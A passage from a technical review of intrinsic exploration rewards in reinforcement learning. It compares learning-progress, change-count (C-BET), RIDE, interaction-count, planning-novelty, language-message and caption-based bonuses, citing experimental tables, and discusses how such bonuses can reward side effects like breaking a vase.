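The first method rewards prediction errors rather than low counts, so E3B and Never Give Up would not necessarily fail in the same way. But its collapse shows that features learned by inverse dynamics do not always protect against noise the agent can switch on.

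The method in the last row, learning-progress monitoring, does not try to separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't. It rewards improvement in a model that predicts the next observation o′ from the current observation o and the action a:

r = g(o, a) − log E(o′)

E is the mean squared error of the current model's prediction. A second network, g, estimates the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the model would have made. If training has cut the error from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is log 2, about 0.69. If the television shows pure noise, the old and new models predict equally badly, and the reward averages zero.

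The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least a constant times the information gained about the model. A large gain therefore guarantees a large reward, but from this bound alone, a small gain could also produce a large reward.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random other digit. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps, while an episodic bonus based on similarity stayed higher for the random images. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, the learning-progress agent visited 1,434 when one wall showed noise and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs, more than any other method tested in each case. Without noise, the similarity bonus did slightly better than learning progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress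 agent began to earn substantial rewards within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for random network distillation.

Rewarding learning progress gives different results in the room from either a count or an action filter. The robot gets a reward for watching a ticking clock only until its model can predict the clock, and for watching traffic only as long as the predictions improve, even though the robot controls neither. It gets a reward for breaking the vase if the model still has something to learn about how vases break. Once the model can predict the result, breaking another vase brings almost no reward, and driving among the pieces brings no more than viewing any other scene the model already predicts well.

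## Counting changes to the environment instead of states

Every φ so far turns a single state or observation into an item. A change count instead uses the difference between two successive views as the item. Under a state count that includes the door, opening the door makes every spot in the room new again. This doesn't happen under a change count, because driving a metre to the left is the same change whether the door is open or shut. Opening the door is a separate item, and its count rises each time the door opens.

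### The C-BET reward

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, combine a change count with a state count in a method they call C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer). They distinguish two components of exploration. The "agent-centric" component depends on what a particular agent has already seen or can predict. The "environment-centric" component depends on what would interest any agent. Their example is a doorbell, which people still feel drawn to press after pressing hundreds of others. The reward is

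r = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts the view that follows the action and N(c) counts the change c that the action produced.

To compute c, the program joins the views facing north, east, south and west into a 360° panorama, then subtracts the panorama before the action from the one after it. The panorama always starts at north, so turning on the spot doesn't change it and c is zero. Bumping into a wall or trying a locked door without a key also gives zero. All these actions share one counter, which rises quickly. For N(s′), the program uses the ordinary forward view, so a turn can still lead to a view with a low count.

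| Step | N(s′) | N(c) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move to a familiar view | 50 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary move to a new view | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Taking a key, familiar view | 50 | 2 | 0.019 |
| Taking a key, new view | 1 | 2 | 0.333 |

The first and third steps would earn the same reward with a state count alone, but with C-BET, taking the key earns about 20 times as much. The second row shows that a view the agent has never seen earns almost nothing if the agent reached it by a common move, because the two counts are added in the denominator and the larger one largely determines the reward. Parisi and colleagues chose this form because it gives a high reward only when both counts are low.

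The change count N(c) also records what this one agent has done, so it is not strictly environment-centric. If the agent rang a doorbell a thousand times, the count for that change would be as high as the count for walking. Rare changes stay rewarding because the program regularly resets the counts to zero.

### The key, the corners and the size of a change

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the reward with a small grid that contains a key and a door. The agent always faces downwards, so it can take the key only from the square above it. They moved the agent at random, then compared the values of three rewards for each action.

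The state count rewarded going to the corners more than taking the key, because random movement rarely ends in a corner. The second reward measured the size of the change as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe the grid before and after, and it favoured moving. In these lists, the agent's square has the value 10 and the key's square 5. If an empty square is 0, a move changes one entry from 10 to 0 and another from 0 to 10, a distance of √200, or about 14. Removing the key changes one entry from 5 to 0, a distance of 5. The preference for moving therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of numbers. C-BET gave its highest reward for taking the key, which had happened least often.

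A change count avoids this dependence on code numbers because it only checks whether two differences are the same. It still depends on the view from which the program computes the differences, and it does not record what caused them. A car passing the window also changes the panorama. Nothing in the MiniGrid worlds in these experiments moves by itself, so the main results don't cover such changes.

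One extra experiment did include noise, in the form of a ball in the first room that changed to a random colour whenever the agent chose "drop". This is the version of the noisy-television problem in which the agent controls the noise. The ball raised the share of "drop" among the C-BET agent's actions from 6% to 13% and lowered its average success on later tasks from 11.4% to 9.8%. For an agent with state counts alone, the ball raised the share from 6% to 22%, but success also rose, from 9.7% to 17.9%. Parisi and colleagues explain that without the ball this agent had spent too much time opening and closing doors, and the noise drew it away from doing so.

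### Resetting the counts at random

C-BET first trains an exploration policy without any task, so the bonus is the only reward. If the counts kept growing, the bonus would shrink towards zero and every policy would be equally good. Resetting the counts at the start of each episode prevents this but creates another problem, which Parisi and colleagues show with a chain of four states. From A, the agent can go to B or D. From B, it can go to C and back, but once it reaches D, it cannot leave.

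Suppose the reward is 1/N(s′) and the agent takes six steps after leaving A. Alternating between B and C earns 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓ + ⅓, about 3.7. Staying in D earns 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙, about 2.5. When counts reset every episode, the best policy therefore always goes to B and never visits D. If the counts carried over, B and C would soon have high counts and D would be worth visiting.

C-BET keeps its counts across episodes but resets them with a small probability at every step, independently for states and changes. In the experiments this probability was 0.001, so a count lasted 1,000 steps on average, longer than the longest episode, which had 640 steps. Common states and changes therefore still have higher counts on average than rare ones, but the reward never fades permanently. When Parisi and colleagues removed the resets in the test without the coloured ball, C-BET's success rate fell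 from 11.4% to 1.7%, and the agent chose its actions almost at random.

### Three worlds for practice, ten for testing

In the main experiment, the agent practised for 50 million steps in three MiniGrid environments, switching after each episode. The first had a key, a ball, and both locked and unlocked doors. The second added a box, and the third was a series of rooms. The agent used one table of counts for all three. Parisi and colleagues then tested the policy in ten environments, seven of them new.

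The first measure was the number of unique interactions, which are pick-ups, drops and toggles (opening or closing a door, or opening a box) that produce a change not seen before. Picking up and dropping the same key on the same square a hundred times counts as only two unique interactions. C-BET scored highest, but its reward encourages nearly the same behavior that this measure counts. The second measure, how often the policy happened to complete the task before any training on it, is more independent evidence. C-BET completed every task at least sometimes, even when the key was hidden in a box, which it had not encountered during practice. The agent with state counts did well in only five of the environments.

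For training on a task, the program adds a second set of scores to those of the exploration policy. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(f_i(s, a) + f_e(s, a))

where f_i comes from practice and stays fixed, and f_e learns from the task's reward. At first, f_e is close to random, so the agent mostly follows its exploration policy, and the task scores gradually take over. C-BET was the only method to solve the hardest of the box tasks, in which balls also block the doors.

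No method learned MultiRoom-N12, a long series of large rooms with unlocked doors. The C-BET policy had reached the goal there in some episodes before task training, so Parisi and colleagues attribute the failure to the random initial values of f_e, which disturbed a policy that already worked. Rare changes also offer little guidance in this environment, because there is nothing to pick up and every door opens the same way.

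The method also did well in Habitat, a simulator of real interiors. After training in one apartment, the C-BET agent visited more than twice as many places in unfamiliar homes as any of the agents it was compared with, several of which did worse than random movement. The program used a variant of SimHash to turn each view into a 128-entry code, then counted the codes. The agent could only move forward and turn, so it could not change anything in these homes. Every change in its panorama came from its own movement, so the result is evidence about reaching new places rather than about altering the world.

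### Why changes alone did badly

Parisi and colleagues repeated the practice in MiniGrid with different counts, always with random resets, to find out which part of the reward mattered. The figures are success rates before task training, averaged over the ten test environments and three choices of practice environments.

| What the reward counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States and changes (C-BET) | 33.6% |
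| States only | 28.4% |
| Changes only | 18.2% |

Counting changes as well as states gained about five percentage points. Four other ways of combining the two counts gave between 30.4% and 31.9%, so the exact formula matters less than using both counts. Counting only changes was much worse than counting only states.

Parisi and colleagues attribute the failure to how turning is rewarded. A turn leaves the panorama unchanged, so its reward soon fades and the agent learns not to turn, even though it needs to turn to navigate. This happened when the agent trained in a single environment. When it trained in three, the views varied more, so the counts rose more slowly. Computing the changes from the forward view instead of the panorama made the results even worse. The agents also differed in how often they took each action in the test environments.

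| Reward | Turning | Moving forward | Picking up, dropping or toggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-BET | 22% | 52% | 24% |
| Changes only, panorama | 21% | 58% | 20% |
| Changes only, forward view | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The third agent spent most of its time looking around. A turn always changes the forward view, while a step forward or an attempt to pick something up can fail, and in a cluttered room nearly every turn produces a change that has not occurred before. Counting changes between camera images can therefore reward seeking new views as much as counting the images themselves does. To reward the agent for altering the world, the program has to remove changes caused by camera movement, and the panorama removes only those caused by rotation.

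The second row fits the explanation less well. On average, that agent turned about as often as C-BET's, but it moved forward more and handled objects less. Too few turns may therefore not be the only reason for its low success rate.

### RIDE and the size of a change

An earlier method rewards large changes instead of rare ones. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, define the bonus as

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖/√N_ep(s′)

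The numerator is the distance between the features φ of two successive observations. N_ep(s′) is the number of times the new state has occurred in the current episode, and dividing by its square root reduces the reward for going back and forth between two very different states. The features come from an inverse-dynamics network, trained together with a second network that predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The policy uses separate features. If policy training could adjust φ, the agent could raise its reward by pushing the features further apart without acting differently.

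In a maze of seven rooms, Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the average bonus for each type of action over 100 episodes.

| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Prediction error | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

With RIDE, opening a door earned 2.7 times as much as a step forward and 6.9 times as much as a turn. The other two bonuses were nearly the same for all of these actions. The preference for moving in the key-and-door grid therefore does not carry over to RIDE, because RIDE measures distance between learned features instead of the raw code numbers used there.

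The numerator doesn't fall as the agent opens more doors, so the thousandth door can earn as much reward as the first. This helps when every episode has a new map. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents without task reward in mazes of ten rooms. When the maze was always the same, RIDE's agent reached the tenth room and the agent with lifetime state counts reached the ninth. When the maze changed every episode, RIDE's agent still explored all the rooms, while the state-count agent reached only the fourth.

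The reward for repeating the same change also falls more slowly under RIDE than under C-BET. Suppose an agent repeatedly opens and shuts one door, and nothing else changes. Under RIDE, the fiftieth opening in the episode earns 1/√50, or 14%, of the reward for the first. Under C-BET, if both counts started at zero, the first opening earns 1/2 and the fiftieth earns 1/100, which is 2% of the first.

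The two papers report different results on whether RIDE's bonus lasts. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that it was still high after 100 million frames. Parisi and colleagues found that it decayed quickly during practice without a task, and that the resulting agent behaved almost randomly. They say this is because the networks learn MiniGrid's simple rules too fast. Fast learning would explain a vanishing prediction error, but RIDE rewards a distance between features, which need not vanish when the predictions become accurate. The bonus may decay because nothing in the training fixes the scale of the features. Shrinking all the features reduces the error in predicting the next ones, and it also shrinks the bonus. Neither paper tests this explanation.

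### Places, objects and interactions in simulated homes

A realistic home gives the designer many more things to count than the grid worlds, which contain only a few kinds of object. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, compared four kinds of exploration reward using scans of real buildings. One counted visits to places, dividing the floor into squares 0.3 or 0.5 metres wide and giving a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a square. Another rewarded the agent for the area it had seen, whether or not it had been there.

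An agent rewarded only for newly seen area gets no reward for crossing the explored half of a large building to reach the other half. This can cause detachment, the problem that Go-Explore's archive was designed to avoid. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore computed the reward by averaging 1/√n over all the regions in view, where n is the number of times the agent has seen a region. Familiar regions then still add a little to the reward, and less familiar ones add more.

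Which of the two worked better depended on the building. In small, cluttered homes, with about 10 square metres of free floor on average, rewarding the area seen gave the best results, because a well-chosen viewpoint reveals much more than a poor one. In larger and more open buildings, with over 500 square metres on average, counting places did best. The place-counting agent covered 62% as much area there as an agent that knew the layout, compared with 52% for the agent rewarded for area seen. It also visited more objects, but the agents could only move and turn, so "visiting" an object meant having a clear view of it from nearby.

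In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2020) used simulated kitchens where the agent can also interact with objects in seven ways: taking, putting, opening, closing, switching on, switching off and slicing. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time a given action succeeds on a given object, and 0 otherwise. Opening the fridge and closing it are therefore rewarded separately.

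They compared this reward with counts of places and of objects seen at close range. Agents trained on those two counts automatically tried every interaction whenever they reached a new place or object, so they did not miss interactions just because the counts did not reward trying them. The first two columns below come from 1,024-step episodes in five kitchens that were not used in training. The last two show how often, after further training, the agents succeeded at putting an object away in a drawer or cabinet and at heating a pan on the stove.

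| Basis of the reward | Possible interactions found | Attempts that succeeded | Storing | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 9.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Prediction error | 9.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Places | 14.5% | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Objects seen | 16.8% | 4.2% | 10.8% | 0.5% |
| Successful interactions | 22.2% | 8.5% | 27.0% | 19.0% |

The agent rewarded for interactions found about a third more of them than the agent rewarded for seeing objects, and its attempts succeeded twice as often. The contrast was clearest in the heating task, where knowing the stove's location was of little use to an agent that had not learned to put things on the stove and turn it on.

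The reward explains only part of this advantage. A separate network, trained on the agent's earlier attempts, also gave the interaction agent a map of where in the image each action was likely to succeed. A version without this map found fewer interactions. The table therefore compares complete systems and probably overstates the effect of changing what the reward counts.

Nagarajan and Grauman also tried a softer reward of 1/√n for the nth success with the same action and object. Agents trained with it found fewer interactions than agents trained with the original reward, which is 1 for the first success and 0 for any later ones. An agent that repeatedly opens and closes one cupboard earns 1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.71 and so on under the softer reward, but nothing after the first two steps under the original. But the original also gives the same reward for easy and difficult interactions. Slicing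 requires the agent to find and pick up a knife first, and the trained agent found only 0.06% of the possible slicing interactions, compared with 0.44% for an agent acting randomly.

Counting successful interactions differs from counting changes because the designer lists the actions in advance, and the simulator reports only which object the agent acted on and whether the action worked. If the list does not include "break", a robot that knocks over a vase while reaching for a cup gets no reward for the vase. A change count would include the broken pieces without anyone having listed them. The interaction count also leaves out side effects that matter later. In the same kitchens, open cupboard doors blocked agents trained on prediction error and prevented further interactions.

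### A robot arm that leaves itself out of the picture

In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) used camera images to detect changes as a robot arm explored two physical play kitchens, where there was no simulator to supply this information. The arm fills much of the image, so most of the difference between two frames comes from the arm. The researchers trained a network on 200 images to recognize the robot and remove it. The program then compares what remains of the two images, blurring them to suppress shadows and reflections, and marks each point as changed or unchanged.

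ALAN's reward has two parts, neither of which counts how often a change has occurred. The first is the size of the predicted change. The second is the disagreement among several models that predict how the change will develop, which is high where the robot has little experience. Mendonca and colleagues call the first part environment-centric, because it does not depend on what the robot has learned, and the second agent-centric. The environment-centric part fits the doorbell example better than C-BET's N(c) does, since the hundredth opening of a cabinet changes as many points in the image as the first.

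ALAN compares each frame with the first one of the attempt, because the difference between successive frames is too small to detect reliably. This favours changes that last until the end of the attempt. If the robot opens the fridge at step 5 of a 20-step attempt and leaves it open, the door adds to the reward at every remaining step. If it shuts the door again, the door stops adding to the reward. If ALAN compared successive frames instead, opening and shutting the door would both earn a reward.

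The robot made about 100 to 150 attempts for each of six objects, starting each attempt close to the object. Mendonca and colleagues then showed it a picture of a goal and had it use the recorded attempts to reach that goal. The table gives the successes in ten trials for each goal. LEXA, an earlier method, explores wherever its model of the whole scene, including the arm, is uncertain.

| Method | Cabinet open | Knife picked up | Fridge open | Shelf open |
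|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of change only | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| ALAN | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

According to Mendonca and colleagues, LEXA spent its attempts learning about its own arm. Rewarding only the size of the change already worked much better than LEXA, except with the knife, which requires precise control. A knife also covers fewer points in the image than a cabinet door, so picking it up earns a smaller reward. With ten trials per goal, the difference between eight and nine successes on the shelf means little, but the gap between LEXA and the other two methods is large.

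Cutting the robot out of the image removes only one source of irrelevant change. A person walking past the camera or a curtain moving in the wind would still alter the image. The measure also doesn't distinguish useful changes from clumsy ones. Mendonca and colleagues counted knocking over the pot as a successful interaction during exploration. When the knife or the pan fell where the robot could not recover it, a person put it back.

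### Harmful objects and fading curiosity

Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent may become curious during practice about harmful objects it should avoid, and that a self-driving car must not run over pedestrians out of curiosity. Nagarajan and Grauman likewise write that a robot trained to interact with everything may damage its surroundings or itself. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave distinguishing desirable from undesirable kinds of impact to future work.

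The risk arises because C-BET gives the largest bonuses for rare changes, and a vase breaking is rare because it happens at most once per episode. (The section on irreversible changes calculates the bonus for breaking an object under different counts.) During practice, the agent has a reason to protect itself because dying ends the episode and stops further bonuses, but breaking a vase does not end the episode.

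Parisi and colleagues offer a partial remedy in a footnote. If exploration conflicts with the task, the designer can multiply the exploration scores f_i by a factor α that shrinks over time, making an action's probability proportional to exp(αf_i + f_e). Suppose that after practice, "break the vase" has an exploration score 3 points higher than "drive past it", and f_e does not yet favour either. At α = 1, the robot is e³, or about 20, times as likely to break the vase as to drive past it. At α = 0.5, it is about 4.5 times as likely, and at α = 0 the two actions are equally likely.

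The pull towards the vase is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the robot has learned least about the task. Lowering α sooner would reduce the danger, but α multiplies the scores of all actions, so the robot would also lose its preference for picking up keys and opening doors. The robot will avoid breaking the vase in particular only if f_e learns a lower score for that action, which requires a task reward that penalizes the damage.

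## Counting facts and descriptions of the world

Some methods count statements about the world, such as "the door is open", so a change counts only if there is a statement for it. A change count, by contrast, can register a broken vase even if nobody listed that change in advance. In classical planning, the statements are the facts that define the problem. In language-based exploration, they are messages or captions that describe what the agent has done or can see.

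### Combinations of facts in planning

A classical planner starts with a complete description of its problem, made up of yes-or-no facts, actions that change them, and the facts that must hold at the end. Nothing is hidden or random, and only the planner's own actions change the state. The planner searches the states its actions lead to until it finds one that meets the goal. Novelty determines which state the search tries next, rather than serving as a reward.

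*Count-based Novelty Exploration in Classical Planning* (Rosa and Lipovetzky, 2024) builds on an older novelty measure based on tuples, which are combinations of facts. Under that measure, a state is new at size k if it makes some tuple of k facts true for the first time.

Suppose a robot can stand on ten squares, a door is open or shut, and a key is on the floor or in the robot's gripper. At k = 1, the open door is new once. If the robot then drives to a square it has already visited, nothing is new. At k = 2, the pair "door open, robot on square 4" is counted separately, so each of the ten squares is new again the first time the robot visits it with the door open. The open door also forms a new pair with each of the key's two positions. At k = 3, every combination of square, door state and key position is new once.

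The size k therefore determines how finely the measure distinguishes states. At k = 1, the measure behaves much like the density model that treated position and door as independent, and at k = 3 it is a joint count. The number of tuples grows quickly with k. 100 facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Rosa and Lipovetzky consider sizes above 2 impractical to track exactly. With small sizes, however, the search can run out of new tuples and then has to choose between states by other rules.

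Their alternative is to count how often each tuple has occurred and use the lowest count:

c(s) = min N(u)

The value c of a state s is the smallest N(u) over all tuples u of size k that are true in s, where N(u) is the number of earlier states in which u was true. The search prefers states with low values of c. Suppose that, at k = 1, the robot has been on square 4 in 100 earlier states, the key has been in the gripper in 50 and the door has been open in 20. A state with all three facts has a value of 20. If the door is shut instead, the value is 50, because the door has been shut in many earlier states. The search therefore prefers states with the door open until they are no longer rarer than states with the key in the gripper, and it can visit many squares meanwhile.

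The lowest count also shows which fact makes a state novel, which is harder to determine from a learned estimate of novelty. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) resets one variable of a novel state at a time to its earlier value and measures how far the novelty drops. For example, if shutting the door removes most of the novelty and moving the robot back does not, then the open door made the state novel.

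Counting single facts can also lead the search to new pairs, because a rare fact has had few chances to occur together with others. Rosa and Lipovetzky derive a formula for the expected number of new tuples. For pairs, after a long search, it is approximately

(L − 1)βᴺ

where L is the number of variables, N is the count of the rare fact, and β is the average share of the other variables in which the state differs from earlier ones. If L is 100 and β is 0.29, a state has about 29 new pairs when N is 1, 2.4 when N is 3 and 0.2 when N is 5. The derivation treats earlier states as random, and Rosa and Lipovetzky acknowledge that it ignores the structure of real problems.

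They also partition the counts, so the program compares a state only with earlier states that have the same number of unmet goals and the same value on a second measure of progress. Each time the search meets a goal for the first time, it enters a partition with no earlier states, and squares it has already visited count as new again. The partitions link novelty to the task, as the game score did in Choi and colleagues' count of locations.

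In tests on 1,831 benchmark problems, the planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. Some versions discarded poorly ranked states once the list of waiting states was full.

| Rule for choosing states | Solved, full list | Solved, trimmed list |
|---|---|---|
| New single facts and pairs | 1,510 | 1,555 |
| Counts of single facts | 1,510 | 1,568 |
| Alternating between the two | Not reported | 1,600 |

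The totals are similar, but results differ greatly between types of problem. With the trimmed list, counting solved 19 of 20 problems based on the board game Ricochet Robots, compared with one for the older measure. It did worse in various other domains, and Rosa and Lipovetzky note that counts of single facts cannot directly detect a new pair of facts. The alternating version also worked well as a first stage. When a leading planner then tried the problems it left unsolved, the two solved 1,688 in total, compared with 1,626 for the planner alone.

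### Rewarding new messages

A learning agent does not receive a list of facts, but many games describe events in text. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette in a large house. A bonus for new states leads it to explore every room, although it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove.

They added messages to two existing methods. The first is NovelD, which rewards a step from a familiar state to a less familiar one. Their version, L-NovelD, adds a second bonus of the same form:

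r = NovelD(states) + λ NovelD(messages)

The weight λ sets the size of the message bonus relative to the state bonus. Using the message bonus alone gave worse results. Mu and colleagues kept the state bonus because messages can be rare and the agent first has to reach the places where they occur.

The second method, AMIGo, uses a "teacher" network that sets goals for the agent. In the original, a goal is a pair of coordinates, and in L-AMIGo it is a message that has already occurred in training. The agent receives a reward of 1 for achieving the goal. The teacher receives 0.7 if the agent needs at least a certain number of steps to do so, and loses 0.3 if the agent needs fewer or never succeeds. AMIGo raises the required number of steps as the agent improves, rather than lowering a bonus, so easy goals stop earning the teacher a reward.

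In MiniGrid, a grammar provides 652 possible messages about going to, opening, picking up and placing objects. A message appears when the agent completes the action it describes, and each task needs only 6 to 12 messages. MiniHack already displays its own messages. The table gives average rewards over five runs per task, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Tasks | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
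|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (6) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MiniHack (7) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| All 13 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Messages improved AMIGo by 47% and NovelD by 85%. All the MiniHack agents could read the messages, so the gain there came from using messages as targets for exploration. The advantage tended to grow with the size of the environment. In the smallest of three similar MiniGrid tasks, NovelD scored 0.88 and L-NovelD scored 0.90. In the largest, NovelD scored 0.00 and L-NovelD scored 0.88. A larger map has many more states but hardly any more messages.

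In one control experiment, every message earned a fixed reward. Agents kept running into the nearest wall or going to the nearest door, and did worse than agents with no bonus. The method therefore needs a count or some other measure that lowers the reward for easy messages. In another experiment, Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary code number. L-NovelD did about as well with codes as with real words, but L-AMIGo scored 32% higher with real words. For L-NovelD, at least, the benefit came mainly from which states shared a message, and much less from what the words meant.

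### Captions and pretrained image features

Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, tested language in simulated 3D environments, where the same object looks different from every angle. They used the episodic bonus from Never Give Up, which compares each observation with those stored earlier in the episode, but replaced its inverse-dynamics features. One version stored vectors representing captions generated by the simulator. Another stored image features from networks such as CLIP, which are trained on photographs paired with human-written captions, and needed no captions from the simulator.

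In a simulated city, the agents could only move and turn, and the bonus was their only reward. The captions described what the agent was looking at, such as a fire hydrant in a park, but did not give its location. The table shows how many of the map's 1,024 squares the agents visited per episode, averaged over five runs. Not every square was reachable.

| Basis of the bonus | Squares visited |
|---|---|
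| None (random actions) | 60 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 83 |
| Features from an image classifier | 111 |
| Image features trained with captions | 153–162 |
| Captions | 225–241 |
| True coordinates | 346 |
| True map square | 539 |

Agents using captions covered nearly three times as much area as those using inverse-dynamics features, but knowing the agent's location worked much better still. The agents with captions earned their bonus for what they saw, which led them to travel because the views from one street soon became familiar.

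In a simulated house, the agents could also hold and move objects. Captions and caption-trained image features improved sample efficiency by 50–70% when the task was to lift or place an object, and by 18–38% when it was to find one. Nearly all agents using captions or caption-trained features learned to hold objects within 40,000 training updates, while those using inverse-dynamics features took at least 60,000.

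Tam and colleagues also tested whether any coarse grouping of images would work as well. They replaced the captions with others that occurred equally often but grouped images by random visual features. With the real captions, an agent rewarded for captions that were hard to predict learned all the tasks. With the substitutes, it learned to lift objects but not to place or find them. Changing the grouping in this way did more harm than replacing the words with code numbers, as Mu and colleagues had done, although the two experiments used different methods and environments.

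Captions can also remove noise. Tam and colleagues point out that a person would describe any pattern of static as "a TV with no signal", so the flickering screen would count as one item.

### Events, scenes and arrangements

The message "you pick up the key" appears only after the agent picks up the key. Turning the camera cannot produce it, so a bonus for new messages of this kind rewards acting. "Go to the red door" also describes an event, but a bonus for it rewards travel. A caption such as "You can see a bed and a shelf" describes a scene, and the agent can get a new one by turning around.

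The captions in the simulated house mentioned both held and visible objects, for example "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." Suppose a robot can see eight different sets of objects by turning on the spot. It gets eight captions with an empty gripper and up to eight more for each object it picks up. Holding a new object therefore makes every view new, just as the key made familiar squares new in Go-Explore. Tam and colleagues did not compare captions about actions with captions about scenes in the same environment, so the earlier handling of objects is not direct evidence for a difference between the two kinds of caption.

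*Curriculum-Based Multi-Tier Semantic Exploration via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses scene descriptions to guide navigation. Its reward includes a count of newly discovered features and GPT-4o's rating of how worthwhile the scene in an image is to explore. A robot can earn both by finding a better view.

A scene description can still reward acting if it records how objects are arranged. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn images of a tabletop into lists of objects and relations, such as "blue block, stacked on, tray". The model then proposes a new arrangement of the same objects, compares it with similar ones in memory, and selects movements to create it. The method uses a memory of descriptions instead of a 1/√n bonus, but it also depends on which arrangements share a description. Sliding a cup slightly doesn't change the description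 if the cup is still "near" the tray.

The states this system reached had 4.1 to 7.8 times the entropy of those reached by two methods that reward new observations. Without its memory, the system produced 22% fewer different arrangements. Counting different arrangements favours a system designed to produce them. In a more independent test with five objects on the table, a policy trained on the system's data reached 58% of the goals it was shown as pictures, compared with 8% and 0% for policies trained on data from the other two methods.

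### Changes without a word

Whoever writes the vocabulary decides which changes can earn a bonus. The table shows three of these vocabularies applied to the room with the door and the vase.

| Event | "Go to", "open", "pick up", "put next to" | "You can see …" | "Near", "stacked on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera turns | No | Yes | No |
| The door opens | Yes | Only if captions mention whether it is open | No |
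| The door shuts | No | Only if captions mention whether it is open | No |
| The vase breaks | No | Only if captions mention the damage | Only if the pieces count as objects |

With the first vocabulary, as with a position count, the robot gets no reward or penalty for breaking the vase, though it can no longer earn bonuses for messages about moving the vase. Similarly, if no fact describes the vase, a planner cannot distinguish states where it is whole from states where it is broken.

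If the message "the vase breaks" were added, L-NovelD would reward the robot for breaking the vase, because the message would be new. The bonus is never negative, so it could not penalize the damage. Mu and colleagues warn of the risk from messages that describe harmful behaviour. Lee and colleagues' system has a separate check that can reject unsafe or unstable plans, however novel they are.

A language model can determine which messages are rewarded. *Motif* (2023) turns a model's preferences between NetHack messages into a reward, and *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) has a model label messages as helpful or unhelpful. The labelling prompt gives killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples of progress, so whoever writes it still influences which events are rewarded. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for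 Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for new states with a model's judgement of how important their contents are to the task. In all three methods, a side effect that the model judges irrelevant would get little or no reward from that judgement.

Language models can also write the vocabulary itself. Two systems from 2025 do this, though for robot planning rather than a novelty bonus. In *ExoPredicator*, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes the facts the planner will use. The prompt specifies a small set of essential facts and excludes any that describe only an object's pose. If the robot just pushes an object aside, there may therefore be no fact that records the change.

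*SkillWrapper* (2025) starts with no facts and adds one only when its model of the robot's skills fails to explain what happened. For example, the model may predict that a skill will work in two situations when it works in only one. A language model then proposes a fact that distinguishes them. If a shut door makes "fetch the cup" fail, the system can add a fact about the door. It might never add one about a broken vase if the vase never affects the outcome of a skill.

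## Counts for language models and the agents built on them

A language model can also be the agent that earns the bonus. When reinforcement learning trains a model to solve mathematical problems, the state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the end of that text, which gives the next state, so no transition is random and no part of the state is hidden. The ordinary reward usually comes only once, at the end, for a correct answer.

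This kind of training tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared a model during training with the original model, drawing the same number of responses from each. The model in training solved new questions faster at first but solved fewer in total. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved, even though those questions gave it no reward to learn from.

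Counting exact texts can't correct this, for the same reason that MiniHack's clock made NovelD fail. The text grows with every token, so no state occurs twice in a response. Long responses also rarely match word for word, so the designer has to decide which texts to count as the same.

### Coin flips on a hidden layer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate the count with a coin-flipping network. This is the method mentioned earlier, in which a network learns to predict random strings of +1s and −1s. If each string has d entries, the network's prediction f(s) for a state s satisfies

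‖f(s)‖²/d ≈ 1/N(s)

The left side is the mean squared entry of the prediction. After four visits, for example, each entry is the average of four flips. All four agree with probability 1/8, which gives a square of 1. Exactly three agree with probability 1/2, which gives a square of 1/4. Otherwise the flips cancel to 0. The expected square is therefore 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4, or one over the number of visits. A single entry gives a very noisy estimate, with a typical error of 0.31. Zhang and colleagues use 20 entries, which reduces the error to about 0.07.

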